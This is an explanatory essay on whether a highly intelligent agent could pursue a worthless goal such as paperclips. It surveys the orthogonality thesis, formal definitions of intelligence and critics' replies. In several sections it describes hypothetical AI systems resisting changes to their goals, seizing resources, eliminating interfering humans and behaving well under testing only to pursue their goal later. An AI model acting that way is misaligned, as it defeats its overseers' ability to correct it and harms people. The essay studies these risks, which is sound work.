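# Does intelligence by definition include wisdom about goals?

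## What is the dispute about?

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether an agent with a worthless goal can be highly intelligent. Much of the argument concerns an imaginary machine called the paperclip maximizer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, defines it in *Paperclip maximizer* as an agent that takes whichever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. More exactly, it scores a possible future only by the number of paperclips in it times the number of seconds each one lasts, so two paperclips that last a year count as much as one that lasts two years. The machine need not calculate perfectly. Once it has worked out where two actions lead, it only has to prefer the one from which it expects more paperclips.

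The philosopher Nick Bostrom published an early version of the example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and he listed "general wisdom" among those fields, though a later definition of his does not. He saw nothing to stop such an intellect from having a completely arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and from fighting off every attempt to change it. In his scenario, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the machine's goals, and the machine turns the earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

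Yudkowsky believes that he was the first to use the paperclip example. In MIRI's transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), he tells Harris, a neuroscientist and podcast host, that he was answering people who thought that whatever a smarter being created would be worthwhile, and that humans should not stand in its way. He worried that a powerful AI would end up with a "randomly rolled utility function" (a utility function is a rule that scores every outcome), and that the top-scoring outcome would happen to be a tiny molecular shape like a paperclip, even though nobody in this version asks for paperclips.

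A common reply is that nothing so stupid could be that intelligent. One reader who commented on Scott Aaronson's blog in 2012 refused to call a paperclip maximizer "intelligent in any shape, way, or form", after complaining that nobody in the discussion had defined AI. On LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, a participant in the thread *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis* recalls several conversations in which the other person insisted that a smart AI would surely be able to tell right from wrong, since humans can. Stuart Armstrong wrote *General purpose intelligence* to make philosophers who think this way argue for their view instead of assuming it. LessWrong's reference entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* concedes that turning the planet into paperclips may seem "more like super-stupidity than super-intelligence". Harris rejects the assumption but states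 it most fully, as the view that a system more competent than we are would by definition form only goals that we would recognize as ethical or wise. These reports show that the reply is familiar, but they give little idea of how many people would stand by it.

### The orthogonality thesis

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is what it pursues only because that helps it achieve a final goal. For the owner of a paperclip factory, making paperclips is an instrumental goal. She sells them to provide for her family or her old age, and she would make something else if the market collapsed. The paperclip maximizer has paperclips as its final goal and would keep making them even in a world without paper. A final goal is called stupid here if nearly everyone judges it worthless. Yudkowsky picked paperclips as an extreme case. In the MIRI transcript, he allows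 that a superior mind might value things whose worth humans cannot yet see, but he denies that paperclips are among them, however long one examines a paperclip.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the example into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. He calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes" because an agent's position on one does not determine its position on the other. His other examples are an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and one that only wants to calculate the decimals of pi. More reassuringly, the thesis also implies that a superintelligence could care about human welfare.

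Bostrom hedges the thesis. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a very complex goal. An agent must also connect a goal to the way it makes decisions to count as having that goal, which may take processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. None of these limits concerns how good the goal is. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who criticize the way others use the thesis, also assume in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that Bostrom's hedges exclude paradoxical goals and set no ethical limits.

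The thesis is also only about what is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen final goal might be hard in practice, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence. A possible combination may also be unlikely. According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Armstrong meant that few pairings of high intelligence with a motivation are impossible, but worded this as though high intelligence were about equally likely to come with any set of motivations. That is a far stronger claim. Someone can accept that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist and still think that nobody will ever build one.

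Bostrom argues that the thesis sounds wrong to so many people because they habitually picture all minds as human. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the television comedian, seem very different to us, yet their brains were nearly identical in structure, and they would be close neighbours in the space of all possible minds. We associate intellectual development in people with scientific curiosity, concern for others and humility, so we expect the same virtues in a machine. This plausibly explains where the intuition comes from, but it doesn't show that the intuition is false, because a belief formed by looking only at humans might still be true of other minds.

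Bostrom's 2003 paper answers the objection that the machine would eventually see that paperclips are pointless and give them up. People do sometimes revise a final goal after reflecting on it. But Bostrom argues that an agent judges a change of goal, like any other option, by how well it would serve its current goals. The machine would refuse to stop caring about paperclips because that would lead to fewer paperclips. He compares it to a true friend, who wants to go on caring about you because they care about you. The argument applies to an agent with one clearly identified top goal, and Bostrom admits that humans, with their competing drives, may not have one.

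By 2012 Bostrom had a list of exceptions that apply to artificial agents too. An agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trust it in a bargain. It might come to value compassion because it already wants to be the kind of agent that does. It might discard part of a complicated goal because that part isn't worth the resources needed to store it. But in all these cases the agent changes a goal to serve goals it already has. It never discovers that what it wanted was worthless, as the objector hoped it would.

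### Two definitions of intelligence

Bostrom uses the narrow definition of intelligence, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Müller and Cannon call this ability instrumental intelligence because it serves whatever goal the agent happens to have. Bostrom chose this definition because he wanted to work out what different kinds of system would do. He takes no position on whether an agent with a bizarre final goal could be fully rational, a word that some philosophers use in a more demanding sense. He observes that an agent might fall short of important standards of rationality or morality and still be powerful enough to have a strong influence on the world.

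On a broad definition, judging goals well is part of being intelligent. Müller and Cannon lean toward this view when they discuss general intelligence, the cognitive ability that humans use across all domains. They take this ability to include reflection on goals. A woman raised by her parents to count grains of sand, they argue, could think about that goal and revise it, including on ethical grounds. One would expect an intellect far greater than a human's to be capable of the same. They also consider the suggestion that an intelligent agent might be unable to reflect on its goals, or might reflect and never change anything. They reply that humans sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones.

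It is hard to deny that humans can reflect on their goals, but the reply to the paperclip example requires more than that. People who reflect on their goals sometimes keep bad ones, and some reason their way into worse ones. For intelligence to rule out stupid goals, it would have to come with wisdom about goals, meaning the ability to judge which final goals are worth having and the disposition to act on that judgement. An agent that could examine its goals but judged them badly, or judged them well and did not care, might still make paperclips for ever.

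The two definitions lead to different judgments about the same machine. Suppose a paperclip maximizer has outwitted every government on earth and is building factories on Mars. It is extremely intelligent by the narrow definition, but by a broad one it lacks part of what intelligence includes, and someone who holds a broad definition may deny that it is intelligent at all.

### The thesis in the argument for AI risk

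The thesis attracts interest mainly because it is part of an argument that AI could destroy humanity. Müller and Cannon reconstruct that argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the thesis itself, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. A machine that nobody can control could then have a goal that human survival obstructs, and it would have the means to destroy humanity. If great intelligence guaranteed good goals, losing control of such a machine would be much less alarming, and might even be welcome. Müller and Cannon accept both premises on some reading, but argue that the word "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. At least one doubter of the argument accepts that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Caplan to name the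 step he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

Bostrom adds to this the thesis of instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals, including staying in existence, keeping their final goals unchanged, improving their reasoning and technology, and acquiring resources. A machine whose only final goal was to make paperclips could therefore have reason to take the matter and energy people depend on, and to get rid of anyone who threatened to interfere, even if it bore them no ill will.

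### Three complaints in one word

People who call the paperclip maximizer stupid may be complaining that it misreads its instructions, that it chooses bad means, or that its final goal is worthless. These complaints are easy to confuse. For example, Müller and Cannon quote the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on the fear that superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess common sense", and a lack of common sense could mean any of the three.

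The paperclip maximizer may know what its makers wanted and still pursue a different goal. In Bostrom's story the programmers gave it the wrong goal, and in Yudkowsky's they failed to give it the goal they had in mind. Yudkowsky complains in the MIRI transcript that the popular retelling, in which somebody puts an AI in charge of a paperclip factory, has obscured this. Suppose a factory owner tells a machine to make paperclips, meaning enough to fill her orders, and it sets out to make as many as physics allows because it misunderstood her. The critic would then have a good point, because a machine that can outwit humanity ought to be able to work out what a factory owner wants. Bostrom thought so too, and proposed in 2003 that people might enlist a superintelligence to help determine the real intention behind their requests.

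Choosing bad means is a failure of intelligence on anyone's definition, and the paperclip maximizer looks stupid partly because its conduct would be a terrible means to human ends. According to LessWrong's entry, turning the earth into paperclips would be stupid for a human, because it would sacrifice life, love and variety, which humans want for their own sake. The machine wants none of these, so it sacrifices nothing it cares about. Conduct that seems senseless can be good planning for an odd goal. Bostrom imagines an agent whose final goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it keeps checking the count and acquiring resources for more checks. Each check makes it very slightly more probable that there really are 32 good paperclips, so another check is the agent's best move as long as its goal gives it no better use for the resources.

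The narrow and broad definitions differ over the remaining complaint, that the final goal is worthless. A goal can be dangerous without being worthless. LessWrong's entry gives the example of eliminating cancer, which few people would call a worthless goal but which a machine could achieve by vaporizing every human at once. So a proof that no intelligent agent could have a worthless goal would not by itself show that intelligent machines are safe.

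The three complaints differ in what would fix the machine. If it misreads its instructions, it needs better comprehension, and if it chooses bad means, it needs better prediction and planning. With both improvements, the paperclip maximizer would make more paperclips. To stop, it would have to see that paperclips are not worth making and care that they are not. The two sides disagree about whether a mind that cannot do this lacks intelligence or something else.

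## How do definitions of intelligence in AI research treat goals?

AI researchers usually define intelligence as some kind of success, which requires a goal. So we can ask of each definition where the goal comes from and whether an agent gets any credit for having a good one. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Marvin Minsky, another founder, called it "the ability to solve hard problems". Neither definition specifies whose goals or which problems. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) quotes both in a long survey of definitions and offers its own mathematical formula, by which the paperclip maximizer scores surprisingly low.

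### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter's formula formalizes their definition of intelligence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range ..." They distilled it from psychologists' definitions, many of which mention succeeding or adapting without specifying a goal.

To measure this ability, an examiner has to let the agent know the goal. Legg and Hutter considered building the goal into the agent, but this would limit each agent to one goal. Explaining the goal in words would rule out agents without language, and it doesn't work well even on dogs. They settled on reward, a number that the agent receives from its environment to show how good its current situation is. The agent's task is always to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns reward differs between environments. People train animals in the same way, so a dog that only wants treats can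 learn many different tricks.

In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The coins, the rules and the payments together make up the environment. The formula for the agent's intelligence is

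Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far, and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter require that this total never exceed 1, so they don't have to decide how patient an intelligent agent should be. Suppose that, without this cap, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another earns 0.2 a round for 80 rounds as it explores, and 1.0 a round from then on. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it is behind. Which did better depends on how much late rewards should count. Under the cap, the environment's own schedule of rewards determines how much they count, so even the agent's patience, which might seem to be part of judging goals well, is set from outside.

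K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count for more. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to favour agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, someone who sees the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, although a polynomial that continues with 58 also fits those four numbers.

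The Σ adds up the weighted results over every environment that a computer could simulate and that respects the cap. An agent that excels at only one thing therefore scores badly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess. Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, since no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition and leave a practical test to later work.

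### A worked case

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there were only two environments, one that rewards the agent for winning a game and one that rewards it for making paperclips. The game environment has a complexity of 2, so its weight is 1/4, and the paperclip environment has a complexity of 3, so its weight is 1/8.

| Agent | Reward in the game (weight 0.25) | Reward for paperclips (weight 0.125) | Υ |
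|---|---|---|---|
| Serves whichever reward is on offer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.325 |
| Always makes paperclips | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1375 |
| Plays the game but refuses to make paperclips | 0.9 | 0 | 0.225 |

The agent that serves any reward scores highest because it does whatever is rewarded, getting 0.225 from the game and 0.1 from the paperclips. The agent that always makes paperclips makes them better than the other two but loses nearly all the reward in the game. The agent that refuses to make paperclips might be the wisest of the three, but it loses 0.1 by refusing.

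In this example, paperclips have half the weight of the game only because their environment takes one more bit to describe. If the two complexities were swapped, the obliging agent would still come first, with 0.3125, but the paperclip maker would rise to 0.2375 and the agent that refuses would fall to last, with 0.1125. The formula has no term for whether a goal is worthwhile, but an agent that keeps its own goal, good or bad, loses points wherever the reward is for something else.

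The agent in the table is more rigid than a real paperclip maximizer would need to be. A maximizer that planned ahead would play the game for reward whenever it expected that to produce more paperclips. It would still do badly where pursuing reward didn't produce more paperclips.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, reach a harsher result by allowing punishments, which are negative rewards. They define a mirror image of every environment by reversing the sign of each reward. They show that one can choose the reference machine so that an environment and its mirror image always have the same complexity, and so the same weight. On such a machine, an agent that makes paperclips regardless of reward earns 0.9 in the paperclip environment and loses 0.9 in its mirror image. Its rewards cancel in the same way in every other pair of environments, so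 its intelligence is exactly zero. Some agents score below zero, because an agent that pursued punishments as ingeniously as another pursued rewards would get the negative of the other's score.

A paperclip maximizer gets zero on this measure because it pursues its goal whatever it is rewarded for, and an agent that worked on curing diseases in the same way would also get zero. The score therefore doesn't support the view that a paperclip maximizer is unintelligent because its goal is foolish. Alexander and Hutter themselves observe that measuring intelligence as average performance might conflict with some everyday uses of the word.

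The result also casts doubt on a claim about safety. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) write in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that the Legg-Hutter definition "measures what matters for control", because a more intelligent agent will have more control over whatever relates to its goals. They expect that when two agents with very different scores want conflicting things, the higher-scoring one will typically win. This is plausible if both agents seek reward. But an agent with a fixed goal of its own could be very good at achieving it and still score low, because the formula adds up rewards regardless of what the agent wants. Legg and Hutter noticed a related problem. They point out that reward in people is internal, like the pain of touching something hot, so a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. They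 made this system part of the environment for simplicity. They also warn against giving the agent complete control over its rewards, since the perfect agent could then award itself the maximum, much as a person might take drugs.

### AIXI

A theoretical agent called AIXI, which Hutter had described some years earlier, has the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure. AIXI starts by assuming it could be in any computable environment, and considers simpler ones more likely. As it receives observations and rewards, it drops the environments that don't fit and adjusts the probabilities of the rest. Before each action, it works out every possible future in each remaining environment, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) describes it as a combination of perfect inductive inference with the standard theory of rational choice.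 Nobody could build AIXI, because its calculations depend on K and would take far too long even if K were computable, but it shows what a perfectly intelligent agent would do under the definition.

AIXI does not need wisdom about goals. It can be uncertain about what will earn reward and learn that it was wrong, but it cannot evaluate whether the reward is worth having. Müller and Cannon endorse Fox and Shulman's (2010) observation that AIXI and similar systems cannot revise their reward functions. In an environment that rewarded only making paperclips, AIXI would make paperclips and still count as the most intelligent agent possible.

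### Goals that belong to the agent

Bostrom, by contrast, treats the goal as the agent's own. He has defined superintelligence twice and intelligence itself once. His 2003 definition of superintelligence includes "general wisdom" in its list of fields, but this doesn't commit him to the broad definition of intelligence, because the same paper contains the paperclip example. Bostrom wrote in the abstract that, to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit, a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, but that its designers would have to specify its original motivations. A machine could then think about ethics better than any philosopher and still want paperclips, because it could be able to judge goals without being disposed to act on its judgments.

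By 2012 Bostrom had dropped wisdom from his definition and was using the narrow one, on which intelligence is roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning. The agent that always makes paperclips did badly in the worked case, but it could be highly intelligent by this definition. So the two best-known narrow definitions can rank the same machine very differently, even though neither takes account of what paperclips are worth. Bostrom wanted to predict what agents with goals of their own would do, so a measure that penalizes agents for having such goals would have suited his purpose poorly.

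The definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Müller and Cannon quote, again compares machines with people. A superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The definition doesn't mention wisdom, but ethics could well be one of the domains. If it is, a superintelligence would be good at judging goals, unless ethics is one of the exceptions that "virtually" allows. But the definition covers only how well the machine thinks about goals. Like the 2003 definition, it doesn't require the machine to care about its conclusions.

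Müller and Cannon also quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who in 2019 measured intelligence roughly by how likely an agent's actions are to get it what it wants, "given what it has perceived". The last clause means that an agent gets no credit for luck. Legg and Hutter make the same point with a game. A questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to answer "Yes", but the questioner intends to shoot anyone who does so this time. A player who has noticed no pattern might answer "No" and live, but the sensible player still made the more intelligent choice.

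Russell's definition measures how well an agent chooses based on what it knows, and takes the agent's goals as given. A machine's goals have usually come from its makers. Russell describes the standard model of AI this way: "we build optimising machines, we feed objectives into them, and off they go." Müller and Cannon emphasize that the objectives then stay the same however intelligent the system becomes. Keeping objectives fixed seems to be a habit of the field rather than a mathematical requirement. Müller and Cannon cite Vassend's (2021) remark that the literature has apparently neglected even the possibility of updating a utility function, although nothing in formal decision theory rules it out.

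### Definitions without a goal

Not every definition mentions goals. In 1995 the AI researcher Pei Wang defined intelligence as the ability of an information-processing agent to adapt to its environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter quote this definition but object to the part about resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. Wang's definition also doesn't specify the standard for judging how well an agent adapts, which might be survival, reward, or the agent's own purposes. An agent could therefore meet the definition while pursuing an unwise goal, such as filling the world with paperclip factories.

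Some researchers doubt that an intelligent system must have goals. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), which builds on the Legg-Hutter formula, calls this requirement debatable. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without an objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but they argue that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. Everitt and colleagues cite Eric Drexler's argument that a set of AI tools that did more and more of AI research could become superhumanly intelligent without containing any agent that plans to achieve a goal. They also cite Weinbaum and Veitas, who write about open-ended intelligence and in 2016 criticized the assumption, common to most theories of general AI, that an intelligent system is a rational agent. If these critics are right, a highly intelligent system might have no final goal to assess, and the dispute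 about stupid goals would not apply to it. The dispute would still apply to any system with final goals, and Bostrom expects that people will have strong incentives to turn tools into agents.

### Recent definitions of general AI

Since Legg and Hutter wrote, interest has moved to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals humans across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". The paper scores AI out of 100%, giving equal weight to ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Wisdom about goals is not among them, although the quoted phrase by itself could include it, since many well-educated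 adults can tell that counting grains of sand is no way to spend a life.

In the AGI definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, goals appear under on-the-spot reasoning, which includes planning. They describe planning as "devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal", so the tester provides the goal. The only kind of judgment with its own entry is musical judgment, which concerns simple patterns in music. A machine could score 100% with any final goal, or with none. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, this approach excludes autonomous agency and leaves unclear whether performing when prompted is enough.

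Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which psychologists have built up from over a century of test results. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from that theory and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. None of the 16 is an ability to judge which goals are worth having, so Hendrycks and colleagues probably inherited the omission of wisdom from the theory rather than choosing it.

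In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring general intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than by how well it performs at any particular task. His ARC-AGI-1 puzzles show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. The puzzle's designer decides what counts as a solution.

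*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which presents the latest version of the test, lists "Goal-Setting" as one of four components of the intelligence that the test is meant to measure. It describes this component as the ability "to identify interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions", which is close to what people mean by judging goals. The player's task is more modest. It must find out what its actions do and what counts as winning, without being told the rules or the objective. It sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Each level ends when the player meets a win condition, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with human players.

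The game's developers chose every win condition in advance, so the player is discovering a goal that someone else set. A player that spent its turns on a different arrangement of the grid because it found that more interesting would score lower. The player also has little basis for judging one outcome worthier than another, because the designers left out language, recognizable objects such as flowers, and cultural conventions such as green for "go". An earlier report from the same project, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), used the phrase "goal acquisition", which fits the test better. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of people playing these games, players also infer the "completion conditions" from what they see.

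Inferring a hidden goal is an ability, and lacking it would be a defect. Legg and Hutter noticed that when examiners guide an animal by reward, they have trouble telling whether it failed to solve the task or never learned what the task was. ARC-AGI-3 makes working out the goal part of the test. A machine that is good at this should be less likely to misread its instructions. But a paperclip maximizer could also be very good at it, and could use it to work out what people want in order to keep them out of its way.

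Researchers have a practical reason not to grade goals. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that could apply to humans, dogs, flies and robots without favouring any species or culture, and grading goals requires choosing a standard of worth. When critics complained that the formula ignores consciousness, emotion and love, Legg and Hutter replied that, for their purposes, these matter only if they measurably affect performance. They would presumably treat wisdom the same way, crediting it only where it earned reward. This policy is sensible for comparing very different machines, but it helps much less with defining intelligence, because a researcher may leave something out of a measure just because it is hard to score.

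| Definition or test | Where the goal comes from | Is the goal itself graded? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, 1995 | Not mentioned | No |
| Bostrom, 2003 | The designers | No, though "general wisdom" is among the abilities |
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | The reward in each environment | No |
| Bostrom, 2012 | The agent, whatever its goal happens to be | No |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Not specified | No, though skill at ethics may be among the abilities |
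| Russell, 2019 | What the agent wants; in machines, usually what the makers put in | No |
| Chollet, 2019 | The designer of the task | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | The tester | No |
| *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026 | The designers of the game, who hide it from the player | No, but the player has to discover it |

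## Why do some hold that a truly intelligent agent could not pursue a stupid goal?

AI researchers mostly define intelligence without asking whether a goal is worth pursuing, so by their definitions a brilliant machine could have a stupid goal. Critics who say that such a machine could not exist may mean that it would not count as intelligent by definition, that no amount of engineering could produce it, or just that nobody is likely to build it. Only the second claim contradicts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

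### Understanding what people want

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, calls the paperclip scenario "self-refuting" because it requires a machine brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, but foolish enough to wreck the world through an elementary misunderstanding. He has the same objection to a story in which a machine floods a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book, he argues that working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence, and that a robot would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it only in a television comedy.

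Richard Loosemore (2014) develops this complaint at greater length in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. He criticizes, for example, a MIRI scenario in which a superintelligence programmed to maximize human happiness rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting in jars. He observes that we would question the sanity of a person who proposed this. He also recalls AI researcher Bill Hibbard's reply to Yudkowsky, who had imagined a machine that learned to recognize happiness from pictures of smiling faces and then filled the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard answered that this machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy, yet too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face. Yampolskiy raises the same puzzle when he worries about superintelligent machines without common sense.

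Loosemore imagines the programmers objecting that the machine's reasoning sometimes goes wrong, and that a plan so contrary to their intentions is a perfect example. A superintelligent machine would already know that its abstract concepts are vague and that it often has to cut a calculation short, so it ought to take the objection seriously. If it carries on anyway, it must be treating its own conclusions as beyond question, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A machine that knows it makes mistakes could not coherently hold this doctrine. Loosemore predicts that it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more account of context, which would make it safe. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a version of the essay for an online forum, claims only that the machine would become "(probably) safer".

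*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online reply to Loosemore, argues that Yudkowsky's machine need not think itself infallible. The machine would listen to its programmers and understand that they had never wanted anyone on a dopamine drip and now regarded the goal they gave it as a mistake. It would still pursue that goal, because nobody had programmed it to want what they want.

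The reply depends on a distinction between understanding a wish and caring about it. Understanding a wish means having accurate beliefs about what someone wants, while caring about it means being disposed to bring it about. A detective can work out what a murderer wants without wanting to help him. An article in Scientific American describes a hypothetical robot that learns how much people value coffee by watching someone's morning routine. The article also warns that some people are evil, and that robots should neither help nor imitate them. A robot that followed this advice would have to understand what an evil person wants and decline to provide it.

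A machine can also do what people want without understanding them. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool not a threat*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks explains that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, doesn't distinguish people from other obstacles. It doesn't know that houses exist or that its job is to clean them, but it cleans them because its makers built it to respond to dirt. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, would understand people in detail but have no interest in serving them.

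Loosemore's argument works against some machines. Suppose a machine wants to make people happy, in the ordinary sense of the word, and concludes that a dopamine drip would do it. That conclusion could be false, and the programmers' horror is good evidence that it is. But if the machine follows a fixed rule that scores the world by counting smiles, it has no mistake to correct, because learning that the programmers regret the rule doesn't change how many smiles each plan would produce. The paperclip maximizer is in this position, since it knows what a paperclip is and may also know that nobody else wants so many.

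Loosemore doubts that anyone could make a general intelligence out of such rigid parts. He favours designs in which goals, like beliefs, emerge from many weak influences acting together. When he wrote, there were about seven billion minds of that type, all human, and none of the rigidly logical type. This is a fair point about what is likely, but many of those people understood exactly what others wanted and did not care.

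A clever machine would understand us, but telling it to do what we mean may not be enough. Loosemore quotes Yudkowsky's warning that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore objects that a machine required to check with its programmers before acting would have to ask them before doing this. He is right about that machine, but Yudkowsky's machine only has to produce satisfaction, and rewiring the programmers would produce it. The makers also have to install the instruction to do what we mean while the machine is still too simple to grasp what they mean by it. When it becomes clever enough, it will pursue whatever they actually installed.

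Pinker separates intelligence from goals. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), and he repeats the sentence in both later pieces. He uses it to argue that clever robots need not want to take over the world. They could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. But if intelligence can serve a goal that odd, it can also serve making paperclips, so Pinker cannot consistently call an intelligent paperclip maximizer impossible. In a passage reposted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he makes a point about wording, calling a system that pursues a single goal and is oblivious to every other "artificially stupid". He also predicts that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a system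 and give it power.

Pinker's claim about the word "intelligence" rests on his view that intelligence includes choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals. But a machine that wants only paperclips has no conflict among its own goals to resolve. His prediction is stronger, because he expects people to test a machine before they hand over control. Tests would probably expose a machine that misunderstands instructions, like the robot that shoots the light. But they would be less reliable the better a machine understands its testers, since it could see that behaving well now would lead to more paperclips later.

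### Understanding how others feel

A related argument is that a sufficiently broad intelligence would understand suffering, and so would become kind. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh, in a 2026 column for Arab News, starts from Bostrom's description of superintelligence as exceeding humans in virtually all domains of interest. Rafizadeh thinks that intelligent people are often better at seeing other points of view and more averse to unnecessary suffering, and that the most intelligent people one encounters tend to be among the kindest. He suggests that an intelligence far beyond ours might therefore discover that cruelty and domination are self-defeating. He admits that he is not using the usual definition of intelligence and that nobody has observed intelligence on that scale. He offers the idea as a possibility that people overlook when they treat catastrophe as the default.

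Rafizadeh's claim is about likelihood, and the evidence for it is thin. The people a columnist happens to meet are a small and unusual sample, and they all have human brains. Even if cruelty were self-defeating, a paperclip maximizer would have reason to avoid it only while kindness produced more paperclips.

The argument would be stronger if nobody could understand a feeling without sharing it. Knowing what agony is like would then require having felt something like it, and whoever feels agony wants it to stop. A mind that fully understood everyone's agony would want to stop all of it, and would put that ahead of making paperclips. But people who have had toothache know what it is like and can still be indifferent to a stranger's. A torturer uses his knowledge of what pain is like against his victim. A machine might also learn to predict how people in pain behave without feeling anything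 itself. One could say that such a machine fails to understand an entire domain and so is not a superintelligence in the fullest sense, but that would only be a point about what the word means.

### Learning facts and values together

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) argues that people could not easily insert objectives into a generally intelligent machine. Its objectives would develop along with its other qualities, as ours do, because it would be embedded in human society and culture. She thinks general intelligence requires common sense, values and social judgment, which would temper the machine's pursuit of its objectives. Her claim covers any possible general intelligence, but her reason for it is that emotions, desires and intelligence are hard to separate in humans, and other minds might be put together differently.

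Heylighen's argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is meant to apply to any mind that has to act in the real world. He starts with animals, which evolved intelligence in order to survive and reproduce, so what they notice and learn depends on what they need. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, it expresses a preference and in effect predicts that the berry is poisonous, because bitterness is a sign of poison. Heylighen counts any systematic preference as a value. Values in this sense direct an animal's attention to the few things that matter.

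Heylighen argues that every intelligence needs some sense of what is relevant before it starts to calculate, because no agent can work through every consequence of every action. He calls this difficulty the frame problem. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are about 30^60 possible games, or 4 × 10^88, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. For a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^2000 possibilities. People get their sense of relevance from a great variety of overlapping and often inconsistent values, which a machine with only one goal would lack. If it set out to eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and it would never finish. Heylighen concludes that a superintelligence obsessed with a trivial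 goal is highly unrealistic.

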